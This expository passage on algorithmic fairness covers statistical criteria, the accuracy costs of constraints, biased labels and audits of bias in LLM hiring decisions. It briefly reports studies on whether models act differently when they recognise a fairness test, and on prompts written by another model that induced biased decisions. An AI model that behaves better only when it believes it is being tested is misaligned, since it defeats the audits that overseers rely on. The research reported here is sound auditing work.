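Long also points out that a system can reach equal false positive rates by levelling down. For example, the makers of COMPAS could raise white defendants' scores until the rates matched, which would not help Black defendants. Fleisher concludes from such cases that forcing the rates to match may be a bad remedy, but unequal rates can still be a useful warning. On Fleisher's view, none of these criteria is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but any of them can provide evidence about it. Similarly, fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of who committed a murder, even though a murderer may wear gloves and an innocent owner may leave prints.

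Hedden agrees that violating the ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness. The main disagreement is over calibration, which Fleisher also treats as evidence.

Some philosophers hold instead that each criterion is necessary in certain settings. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a programme giving cash to pupils who might drop out of school must have equal error rates across groups. Fleisher replies that the same programme could fairly give priority to Black pupils to redress past wrongs, which would make its error rates differ. This reply assumes that affirmative action can be fair, which Fleisher acknowledges is controversial.

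If statistical criteria are evidence about fairness, an auditor has to decide what results a fair system would produce in a particular setting before choosing what to measure. That requires a prior view of what fairness is, and Fleisher's account is compatible with several. A violation is stronger evidence of unfairness the more likely it is in an unfair system relative to a fair one. Suppose that, because base rates differ, unequal true positive rates would occur in 90% of unfair lending systems and 80% of fair ones. Finding them would raise an auditor's estimate of the probability that a system is unfair from 50% to only 53%. If miscalibration would occur in 60% of unfair systems and 5% of fair ones, finding it would raise that estimate from 50% to 92%.

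One finding about a score can also affect whether another is evidence of unfairness. Fleisher imagines a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. To be fair, such a score should be calibrated, and if repayment rates differ between groups, a calibrated score will have unequal error rates. In that case, the unequal error rates are not evidence of unfairness. For COMPAS, Fleisher thinks the unequal false positive rates outweigh the evidence from calibration, because they show which group suffers more from needless detention.

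Base rates also differ in the COMPAS data, so a gap in false positive rates was to be expected, as with the credit score. Fleisher answers that the difference in rearrest rates is itself evidence of injustice, such as biased policing or unequal economic opportunity. But that is evidence about the society in which COMPAS operates, and the scores could still be as fair as the data allow. An auditor should state whether a finding concerns the scores or the society.

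The evidence view also changes how to respond to a failed test. Fleisher warns against "news management", changing the evidence of a problem without changing the problem. The bank could equalise true positive rates by levelling down and pass the next audit without making any more loans in B. If it found data that identified B's reliable borrowers, it could instead narrow the gap by wrongly rejecting fewer of them. Imposing a criterion can still be the right remedy when the model itself caused the problem, for example when biased training data have left its scores miscalibrated.

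Passing a calibration test can also be weak evidence that a system is fair, because ordinary training often produces calibrated scores without any fairness constraint.

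## What a fairness constraint costs in accuracy, and when the labels are biased

A bank that imposes a fairness criterion usually has to change who gets a loan. This costs the bank money if its scores are correct, but it can make the bank's decisions more accurate if the labels used to train the scoring model are biased.

### One threshold for everyone

Suppose again that a repaid loan earns the bank $g$ and a default costs it $l$, so that its most profitable threshold is $t = l/(g+l)$. Lending to someone whose probability of repaying is $r$ then earns, on average,

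$$rg - (1-r)l = (g+l)(r-t).$$

This is positive for everyone above the threshold and negative for everyone below it, so the bank earns most by approving exactly the people above it. Any other rule refuses someone above the threshold or approves someone below it, and loses $(g+l)\,|r-t|$ each time. The applicant's group doesn't appear in the calculation. A fairness constraint therefore reduces the bank's profit unless the most profitable rule already satisfies it.

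Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that when a court deciding bail weighs the violent crimes it prevents against the cost of detaining people, the best rule overall uses one risk threshold for everyone. The best rule that satisfies either demographic parity or equal false positive rates uses a different threshold for each group. For example, it might detain white defendants at a 10% risk of violent crime and Black defendants only at 20%. A single threshold also satisfies one idea of equality, since it holds everyone to the same standard.

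The proof covers only immediate costs and benefits. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. The proof shows that a binding constraint reduces the immediate net benefit, but not whether that loss is justified.

### The price of equal approval rates

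In the lending example, the bank makes 750 loans. To make the same number with equal approval rates, it has to lend to 375 people in each group. As before, it loses the least accuracy by refusing 125 of A's high scorers and approving 125 of B's low scorers.

| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Repaid | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 500 | 250 | 600 | 150 |
| Equal approval rates | 375 | 375 | 525 | 225 |

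If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $1,000, the bank's profit falls from $450,000 to $300,000, a loss of $1,200 for each loan it moves from A to B. If a default costs $2,000 instead, profit falls from $300,000 to $75,000.

The constraint harms some applicants as well as the bank. In A, 100 people who would have repaid lose their loans, while in B, 25 such people gain one. Another 100 people in B get loans and default, which may leave them worse off than if they had been refused.

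### Why error rates differ under one threshold

Even when one threshold applies to everyone and the scores are correct, error rates usually differ between groups. Write $f_s(r)$ for the share of group $s$ with score $r$. The group's true positive rate is

$$\text{TPR}_s = \frac{\sum_{r>t} r\,f_s(r)}{\sum_{r} r\,f_s(r)}.$$

The threshold and the meaning of each score are the same for both groups, so only $f_s$ can make the rates differ. Half of A has a high score, so its rate is 0.4/0.5 = 80%. A quarter of B has a high score, so its rate is 0.2/0.35 = 57%.

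Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold sets the standard for people at the margin, whereas an error rate averages over everyone, including those far from it. They conclude that a gap in error rates is a poor sign of discrimination, because accurate scores and a common standard will produce a gap whenever the groups' risks are distributed differently. Forcing the rates to match often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk. In a rewritten version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that most formal definitions of fairness typically lead to policies that are worse than some alternative by every relevant measure.

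Petersen and colleagues agree that separation is the wrong test for scores, because a model that gives everyone their true risk can violate it.

But they don't think this settles who should get a scarce resource. They consider a standard under which each group's share of the resource should match its share of the people who have the outcome. In the lending example, B contains 41% of those who would repay but gets only 33% of the loans. To match the two shares, the bank would have to move about 59 loans from A to B, and about 35 fewer loans would be repaid.

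The defence of a single threshold also depends on how accurate the scores are. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a woman usually poses less risk of future violence than a man with a similar record. A score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, so a common threshold holds women to a harsher standard. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women and men.

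### Levelling down

When the number of loans is fixed, every loan that A loses goes to B. If the bank only has to equalise error rates, the loans A loses may not go to B. The calculation for equal opportunity showed that the bank can match the true positive rates by refusing reliable borrowers in A without lending to anyone new in B.

Cost-cutting leads straight to this solution. With gains and losses of $1,000, narrowing the gap by one percentage point costs $3,750 if the bank refuses high scorers in A, but $10,500 if it approves low scorers in B. Three possible rules compare as follows:

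| Rule | Change | True positive rates (A, B) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level down | refuse 143 high scorers in A | 57%, 57% | $86,000 |
| Level up | approve 400 low scorers in B | 80%, 80% | $240,000 |
| Guarantee at least 60% | approve 50 low scorers in B | 80%, 60% | $30,000 |

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that fairness methods level down by default, and that researchers don't do the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. For example, if a screening tool finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, a developer could equalise the rates by missing more cancers in the first group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" with minimum rate constraints, which require acceptable performance for every group rather than equal performance across groups.

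The last row of the table is a constraint of this kind. It takes no loans from A and costs the bank less than levelling down. But 40 of the 50 new borrowers in B default, so the group gains less than one would expect from the rates. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and at 57% the bank wouldn't have to change anything.

The levelling-down objection comes from moral philosophy. Derek Parfit named it in a 1991 lecture, as Temkin notes in *Egalitarianism Defended*. It targets the view that equality is good in itself, which implies that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would remove an inequality. Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still much worse overall.

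Two papers challenge that reply. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still leaves very little room for inequality to count against an outcome. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that the usual reply to the charge that egalitarians must sometimes recommend levelling down all things considered is inadequate.

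A defender of equal error rates can avoid this dispute by denying that equality is good in itself. Unequal error rates may instead matter because they result from unfair treatment. Levelling down would then be a bad remedy, but the group with the higher error rate could still have a legitimate complaint.

Hardt and colleagues offer a more practical defence of equalized odds, which is that the bank can recover its losses by making better predictions for the worse-served group. In the example, levelling down costs the bank $86,000, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on data that would identify B's reliable borrowers. This works only if such data exist. Until the bank finds them, the policy that creates this incentive harms the borrowers in A who are refused loans.

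### When a smaller gap costs little

Moving loans from A to B is expensive in the example because the bank has only two scores, both far from a threshold of one half. Suppose instead that each group has 10 applicants at every percentage point around the threshold. To narrow the gap in approval rates by 10 points, the bank raises A's threshold by 5 points and lowers B's by 5. This changes the decision for 100 people, who are on average 2.5 points from the old threshold. The cost is 100 × 0.025 × $2,000 = $5,000, or $100 for each loan moved. Narrowing the gap by 20 points costs $20,000, because it affects twice as many people and they are on average twice as far from the threshold. The first steps towards parity are therefore cheap, and later ones cost more. In practice, accuracy losses vary widely, from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points in Narla's eight evaluations.

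The threshold argument also applies only to rules that use the same scores. A different model may be just as accurate overall but wrong about different people. Suppose a second model uses records of rent payments and approves 450 people in A and 300 in B, and four fifths of those approved in each group repay. The bank still makes 750 loans, 600 borrowers still repay and profit is unchanged, but the gap in approval rates falls from 25 points to 15.

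Such models matter under US disparate impact law, where it still applies, because even a practice with a legitimate purpose can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose equally well. To look for an alternative, a lender trains many models with different features, learning methods and settings. It discards those less accurate than the best model by more than a set tolerance, then chooses the one with the smallest gap from the rest.

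The model with the smallest measured gap between groups may have been chosen by luck. Suppose a lender trains 200 models that all have a true gap of 25 points, and measures each on a separate sample of 500 people per group. The measured gaps will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the smallest will typically be about 17 points. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model again on new data.

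Failing to find an equally accurate model with equal approval rates is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody can train every possible model and a lender that doesn't want to find one can stop searching early. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error doesn't rule out such a model either, because the bank already makes far more errors than the bound requires. Whether one exists depends on what data the bank can get.

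Switching to an alternative model can hurt some applicants even if the lender loses nothing. The second model makes 50 fewer loans in A, and it may also refuse some people in B whom the first would have approved. The bank can't justify these refusals by saying that the new model predicts better.

### The health-cost case

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. When they are biased, a model can increase its measured accuracy by reproducing the bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrests. Among people who commit the same offence, police arrest Black and white people at different rates, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate Black people's risk of reoffending. Developers often switch to predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less distorted, but this is hard to check because records of actual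 offending seldom exist.

The best-known case of a biased label comes from American healthcare. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra care (published in *Science*). The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs instead. It didn't use race, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same medical costs.

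But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. This lower spending made Black patients appear healthier than they were.

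To estimate the effect, the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, asking it to show that the algorithm didn't discriminate.

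This remedy changed the target and imposed no fairness constraint. A calibration test against cost would not have exposed the problem, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

### A constraint that corrects biased labels

When a better label isn't available, a fairness constraint can sometimes make up for a biased one, as Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data*.

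Suppose that B's 1,000 borrowers are in fact like A's, with 500 high scorers, of whom 400 repay, and 500 low scorers, of whom 100 repay. A prejudiced clerk records a random half of B's repaid loans as defaults. According to the records, only 200 of B's 500 high scorers repaid. A model that can tell the groups apart will therefore refuse everyone in B.

Suppose the bank requires equal true positive rates calculated from the same false records. Approving the high scorers in both groups meets this requirement, because the recorded rate is 80% in each group (400/500 in A and 200/250 in B). The clerk removed the same fraction of repayers at every score, which leaves the rate unchanged. Refusing everyone also meets the requirement, but it makes 750 errors according to the records, compared with 550 for approving the high scorers, so training under the constraint finds the correct rule.

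| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint (approve only A's high scorers) | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity (approve high scorers in both groups) | 72.5% | 80% |

A developer who trusted the records would conclude that the constraint had lowered accuracy by 5 points, when it had raised it by 15. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would also have found the correct rule, because 600 of the 1,000 high scorers in the two groups combined are recorded as having repaid. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that wrong labels do the most damage when proxies are strong.

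The method has limits. Let $b$ be B's share of all borrowers, $\eta$ the share of people whose true outcome goes against the best rule (here 20%), and $\nu$ the share of B's repayments that the clerk falsifies. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

$$(1-b)(1-2\eta) + b\bigl[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\bigr] > 0.$$

With groups of equal size, this holds as long as the clerk falsifies less than three quarters of the repayments. Beyond that point, refusing everyone in both groups produces the fewest recorded errors, so the constrained bank stops lending. If A had twice as many borrowers as B, the accurate records from A would be enough for the result to hold unless the clerk falsified every repayment.

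Blum and Stangl also compare other methods, and consider records from which some of B's repayers are missing altogether:

| Method | Repayers missing | Repayments recorded as defaults | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | can recover | can recover | can recover |
| Equalized odds | can recover | fails | fails |
| Reweighting | recovers | recovers | fails |

Equalized odds fails in the clerk's case because the falsified defaults raise the correct rule's recorded false positive rate to 40% in B, compared with 20% in A, so the constraint excludes that rule. Reweighting can fail when some of B's defaulters are also missing, because the recorded share of repayers may then look normal, leaving the method nothing to correct. Demographic parity fails when B's repayers are missing, because high scorers then make up a smaller share of B's records than of A's.

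The proof also assumes that the groups have the same true base rate, that outcomes are equally predictable in both, and that the clerk's victims are a random sample of B's repayers. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate model is fair and meets a robustness condition.

A bank can't confirm these assumptions from its own records. In the original lending example, 35% of B repaid. If the true rate were 50%, a clerk who recorded 30% of B's repayments as defaults would produce the same figure. A fairness constraint costs the bank money if the records are accurate, but may correct the error if the clerk falsified them. Blum and Stangl think equal base rates are realistic for some crimes, where there is evidence that groups offend at similar rates but police arrest them at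 very different rates.

### A gap that biased labels hid

Experiments can provide evidence that records lack. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used an earlier study in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age, the gap measures discrimination.

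Sariola and colleagues deleted rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate, then trained models to imitate the employers. They compared false positive rates, the share of applicants labelled "no callback" that a model selected. When the employers' decisions were used as the labels, a random forest seemed to favour older applicants slightly, by 3.1 percentage points.

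They next repaired the test labels. For each applicant, they estimated how much being young raised the chance of a callback. Starting with the largest effects, they changed callbacks for younger applicants to rejections, and the same number of rejections for older applicants to callbacks, until the callback rates were equal. Judged by the repaired labels, the same random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about 0.01.

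The equal callback rates in the experiment are good evidence that the original labels were biased, but the exact gaps are less certain. Nobody knows which applicants lost a callback because of their age, so the repaired labels are estimates. The test also favours models trained on labels repaired in the same way. The models predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance, with AUCs below 0.6 before any adjustment.

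An employer with only its own hiring records couldn't repair them like this. Real applicants of different ages also differ in experience and skills, so the employer wouldn't know what callback rates a fair process would have produced.

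## Proxies and fairness in large language models

A large language model learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, a stage called post-training. An employer can give such a model a job advert and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. The résumé is free text, so there is no protected-attribute column to delete and no fixed list of features to test one at a time. The employer usually hasn't trained the model on its own past hires, so there may be no target or labels. The same model also answers questions about mortgages and chest pain, so a change that makes its hiring decisions fairer may affect its other answers.

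Auditors mostly adapt a method from experiments in which researchers sent matched résumés to employers. They give a model several versions of one application that differ only in a cue to group membership, then compare the outputs.

### What survives anonymisation

Taking the name off a résumé is a form of fairness through unawareness. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in Singapore. They generated 100 nameless résumés for 100 real job adverts, then made versions of each by adding a short section of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, male or female). They made five versions of each résumé for each group, which gave 4,100 résumés including the originals.

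Language models could easily work out the groups. Their F1 scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. F1 combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of each group that the guesses find, and a perfect score is 1. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers varied how much of the added section it could read:

| Information shown | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
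|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone are enough to infer ethnicity, while inferring gender takes several weaker cues together. Removing the languages might not hide ethnicity, because volunteering at a mosque is also a strong hint. No version included other cues without languages, so this was not tested.

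Tan and colleagues then had 18 models evaluate the résumés in two ways. In one, the model chose between a résumé with the added section and the same résumé without it, or declared a tie. In the other, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group reached the top score for a job. Averaged over the models, the gap between the most and least successful groups was between 0.063 and 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, so in the direct comparisons, the most successful group's win rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the least successful group's.

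With eight groups, some gap between the highest and lowest would arise by chance. The groups ranked in a similar order across models, which is better evidence of bias. Chinese men were most often at the top, and Malay and Indian applicants were near the bottom. Some activities, such as a robotics club, could also be relevant to a job. But in a further test with four models, where only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version still won most often.

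Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably reduce the gap. The average rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in the direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in the scoring, although some models improved. Tan and colleagues chose obvious, stereotyped cues, and they present the results as a measure of how vulnerable models are to such cues, not of how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

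### An audit that found almost nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) reported a very different result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Names were the only demographic cue. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications at a time.

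The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. Even if no model had any bias, about two of these would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons, and none remained significant. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the rates for Black-named and white-named applicants were within about half a percentage point of each other. The models rated Black-named applicants slightly higher, by 0.047 points, but this difference wasn't significant after the correction.

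The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings about as much as any demographic cue. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias. In hiring, a follow-up with more data ruled out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 places, which is smaller than the 0.067 places that an earlier study of charitable aid reported. The tests that ranked borrowers and patients were less sensitive and could have missed a penalty of that size.

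### Why the audits disagree

One possible explanation is that models behave better when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models always ranked all four equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But the models also gave equal rankings every time the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they described those requests as tests just as often. They may therefore have ranked the applications equally only because the applications were otherwise identical.

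The researchers got their ranking results from disguised tests, in which the candidates' qualifications also varied. The models' output identified these as fairness tests unprompted only 2% of the time, so recognition of the tests probably doesn't explain why the rankings showed no bias. The models in the Singapore study also compared nearly identical résumés, but the result wasn't always a tie.

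The choice of cue is a more convincing explanation. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race and gender through names, earlier conversations and explicit statements, and race also through dialect. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues for race led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group did better. In 32% of cases, an auditor using only one cue would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of the racial gap from the one most cues supported. Names usually produced little difference between groups, while dialect and explicit statements often produced more. An audit based on names can therefore find no difference in a model that still responds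 to other cues.

A model can also respond to a proxy without identifying the group. Dialect can serve as a proxy for race because the two are correlated among the people who write the prompts. One of the three models, OLMo 2, never guessed that someone writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. Asking a model to guess an applicant's race is therefore not a reliable way to check whether it uses a proxy.

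Models of different ages also behave differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back white-named applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-named applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. In a similar comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most newer models favoured women. The study tested only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole.

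*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 22 gender biases in six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. It suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, but has no direct evidence for this.

The direction of gender bias can also depend on what a model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including older ones such as GPT-3.5, to estimate salaries. Each model played both a regular recruiter and a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that models from 2023 and 2024 generally rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but mostly offered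 them less pay, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

The male and female résumés in Keita and colleagues' study also differed in wording. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". To separate the two effects, the researchers swapped the wording between the male and female versions of 300 résumés. When DeepSeek acted as a regular recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by 1.47%, and male-coded wording raised it by another 1.03%. The wording had a significant effect for all four models tested in both roles, while the name, title and pronouns had one in only four of the eight combinations of model and role. An employer might defend paying more for technical leadership, so some of the original gap may not be gender discrimination.

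Some apparent bias in language models is only random variation between runs. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had GPT-6 Luna screen the same résumés seven times, and any one run omitted on average about 30% of the model's typical five-person shortlist. Adding or changing a demographic cue displaced between 25% and 50% of the shortlist. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the cues displaced 4% to 15%, less than the 18% that changed in an ordinary rerun. Neither model showed a significant demographic gap in its scores. An auditor who ran each version only once could mistake this instability for bias, but it could also hide a small bias. JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, was almost perfectly stable, so the same study could detect demographic effects of at most 0.37 points out of 100.

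These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has varied all of these factors together. The evidence indicates that names alone have little effect on current models' decisions in simple tests, but it doesn't show that the models ignore proxies.

### When many employers use similar models

A small bias can matter more when many employers share it. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training. In 760 hiring scenarios, each model repeatedly chose between two applicants, one of whom appeared in eight versions that varied by race, gender and age. That applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If a coin toss had determined which applicant each model favoured, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and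 17.3% after.

Most of the increase came from models evaluating qualifications more similarly. With demographic differences averaged out, the correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.377 on average, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.092. All ten models also compared each applicant with the same rival, so part of the exclusion rate reflects weaker applicants losing consistently. In a real job market, applicants would compete against different people.

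Older applicants fared worst, with an exclusion rate of 20.1% for applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were over 45, compared with 14.5% for those who seemed to be under 35. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and lowered it in eight of the ten models. The researchers could test intermediate versions of the Olmo models, and they traced the increased age bias in that family to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also improved the model's ability to pick qualified applicants more than any other stage did.

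An audit of one employer can't detect this kind of exclusion. Suppose three banks each approve half of group A and a quarter of group B, as in the lending example. If their decisions are independent, 12.5% of A and 42% of B are refused by all three. If they all use the same model, those figures rise to 50% and 75%. Each bank's own approval rates are the same in both cases.

### Instructions, training and editing

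The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, which nearly eliminated bias in simple tests. But when the prompt also included a description of a real company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female applicants. In the model Mistral Small 24B, adding details about Meta increased the racial gap from 2 points to 11.

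The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results don't show that current models would stay unbiased if the prompts included realistic company details.

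Fine-tuning can clearly change a model's biases, but the evidence that it can remove them is indirect. Gao and colleagues compared finished models from different years, so they couldn't tell which training step reversed the gap. In Bone and colleagues' study, fine-tuning made age bias worse. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) made a model consistently biased in mortgage decisions by adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer. A lender that fine-tunes a model should therefore audit it again afterwards.

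Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal vectors as it reads a résumé. Their method, which is related to the concept erasure described earlier, finds the directions that separate Black from white applicants and male from female applicants, then moves every vector to the midpoint along those directions. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. They found the directions using separate invented cases that signalled race and gender explicitly or through names and pronouns, but the edit also worked when the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni group, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is good evidence that an edit can neutralise proxies nobody has listed in advance.

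The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. It also requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that uses a closed model can't apply it. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing methods of steering a model's internal vectors have had limited success in equalising outcomes between groups, and proposes using reinforcement learning to find better adjustments. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

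Tripathy and Buckmann also used edits to test for potential bias that a model's outputs don't show. They gave Gemma 3 matched mortgage applications with names typical of Black or white Americans. It approved the two groups at equal rates, but its internal vectors for them moved further apart in successive layers. Adding a multiple of that difference back into the middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. The multiples tested ranged from 5 to 40, so an ordinary name would have a much smaller effect. In the terms used earlier, the model has a representation with proxy capacity but normally makes little use of it. Someone could exploit that representation, however, and in the researchers' tests a second language model wrote prompts that made the decisions biased against Black-named applicants.

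### Fairness criteria for a general-purpose model

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all describe decisions or scores for a particular population, and a general-purpose model has no such population until somebody uses it for a task. If an employer uses a model to screen job applicants, whether the screening meets one of these criteria depends on the model, the prompt, the applicants and the cut-off. The employer can measure selection rates for its own applicants, and can check error rates if it later learns who was qualified, but the model's developer can't certify either in advance for every employer.

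A language model can pass every matched-application test and still fail demographic parity. Suppose the bank in the lending example replaced its scoring model with a language model whose decisions never changed with an applicant's name, dialect or hobbies. The new model could still approve 50% of A and 25% of B because more members of A save. Matched tests are closer to a causal criterion, but they change only the model's input.

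Developers could still require that irrelevant cues never change an answer, whatever the task, but they would have to decide when group membership is irrelevant. Tonneau and colleagues treat a difference between groups as bias only when the right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They therefore limited their medical questions to symptoms for which everyone should get the same advice, and chose legal questions in the same way. But the right answer to other questions, such as whether a medicine is safe, can depend on whether the patient is pregnant. An edit that hides sex from a model may suit résumé screening, but it could be dangerous if it stayed on when the same model gave medical advice.

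Even when group membership is relevant, the model may guess it wrongly. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99% of cases when their race was stated in the prompt, but in only 9% to 36% when the cue was a name, depending on the list of names. A model that adapts medical advice to a patient's group should therefore rely on what the patient has said about their group, or ask about it, instead of inferring it from a proxy.

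## What statistical fairness leaves out of justice

A criterion could be necessary for fairness without being enough for justice. For example, a lottery that lends to 40% of applicants satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but it refuses most of the people who would repay. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) accept that a lottery is a fair procedure but point out that its outcomes can still be unjust. Deciding which outcomes are unjust requires a theory of justice, and different theories support different criteria.

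### From a theory of justice to a criterion

Loi and colleagues propose a principle that connects the two. Someone who applies it has to specify three things:

- $J$, the justifier, is whatever makes it just for one person to receive more than another, such as need, responsibility or desert.
- $U$ is the benefit or harm that people receive.
- $G$ is a socially important group, such as a race or sex, that doesn't itself justify unequal outcomes.

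A procedure is fair only if equally deserving people can expect the same benefit whichever group they belong to:

$$E(U \mid J = j, G = g) = E(U \mid J = j, G = g').$$

A procedure can still be fair when other kinds of luck make some of its outcomes unjust, such as when a court happens to acquit innocent people more often if they were born on an odd-numbered day.

The principle leads to separation when the decision is the benefit and the actual outcome justifies it, so Loi and colleagues want equal error rates for cash grants to pupils at risk of dropping out. Sufficiency follows when the outcome is the benefit and the decision justifies it. In their example, a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars advises some of them not to because they are too likely to crash. If survival is the only benefit that counts, and people who ignore the warning have a weaker claim to it, then drivers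 who received the same advice must be equally likely to survive in every group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose an unusual moral theory to get this result.

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by separating procedural fairness from distributive justice. Hinsch argues that a fair procedure needs equal predictive values but not equal error rates. A bank doesn't know in advance who will repay, so it should use what it does know, including whom it is about to refuse, to estimate the risk of misjudging people. In the lending example, 20% of the people refused in each group would have repaid, so the procedure is fair by this standard.

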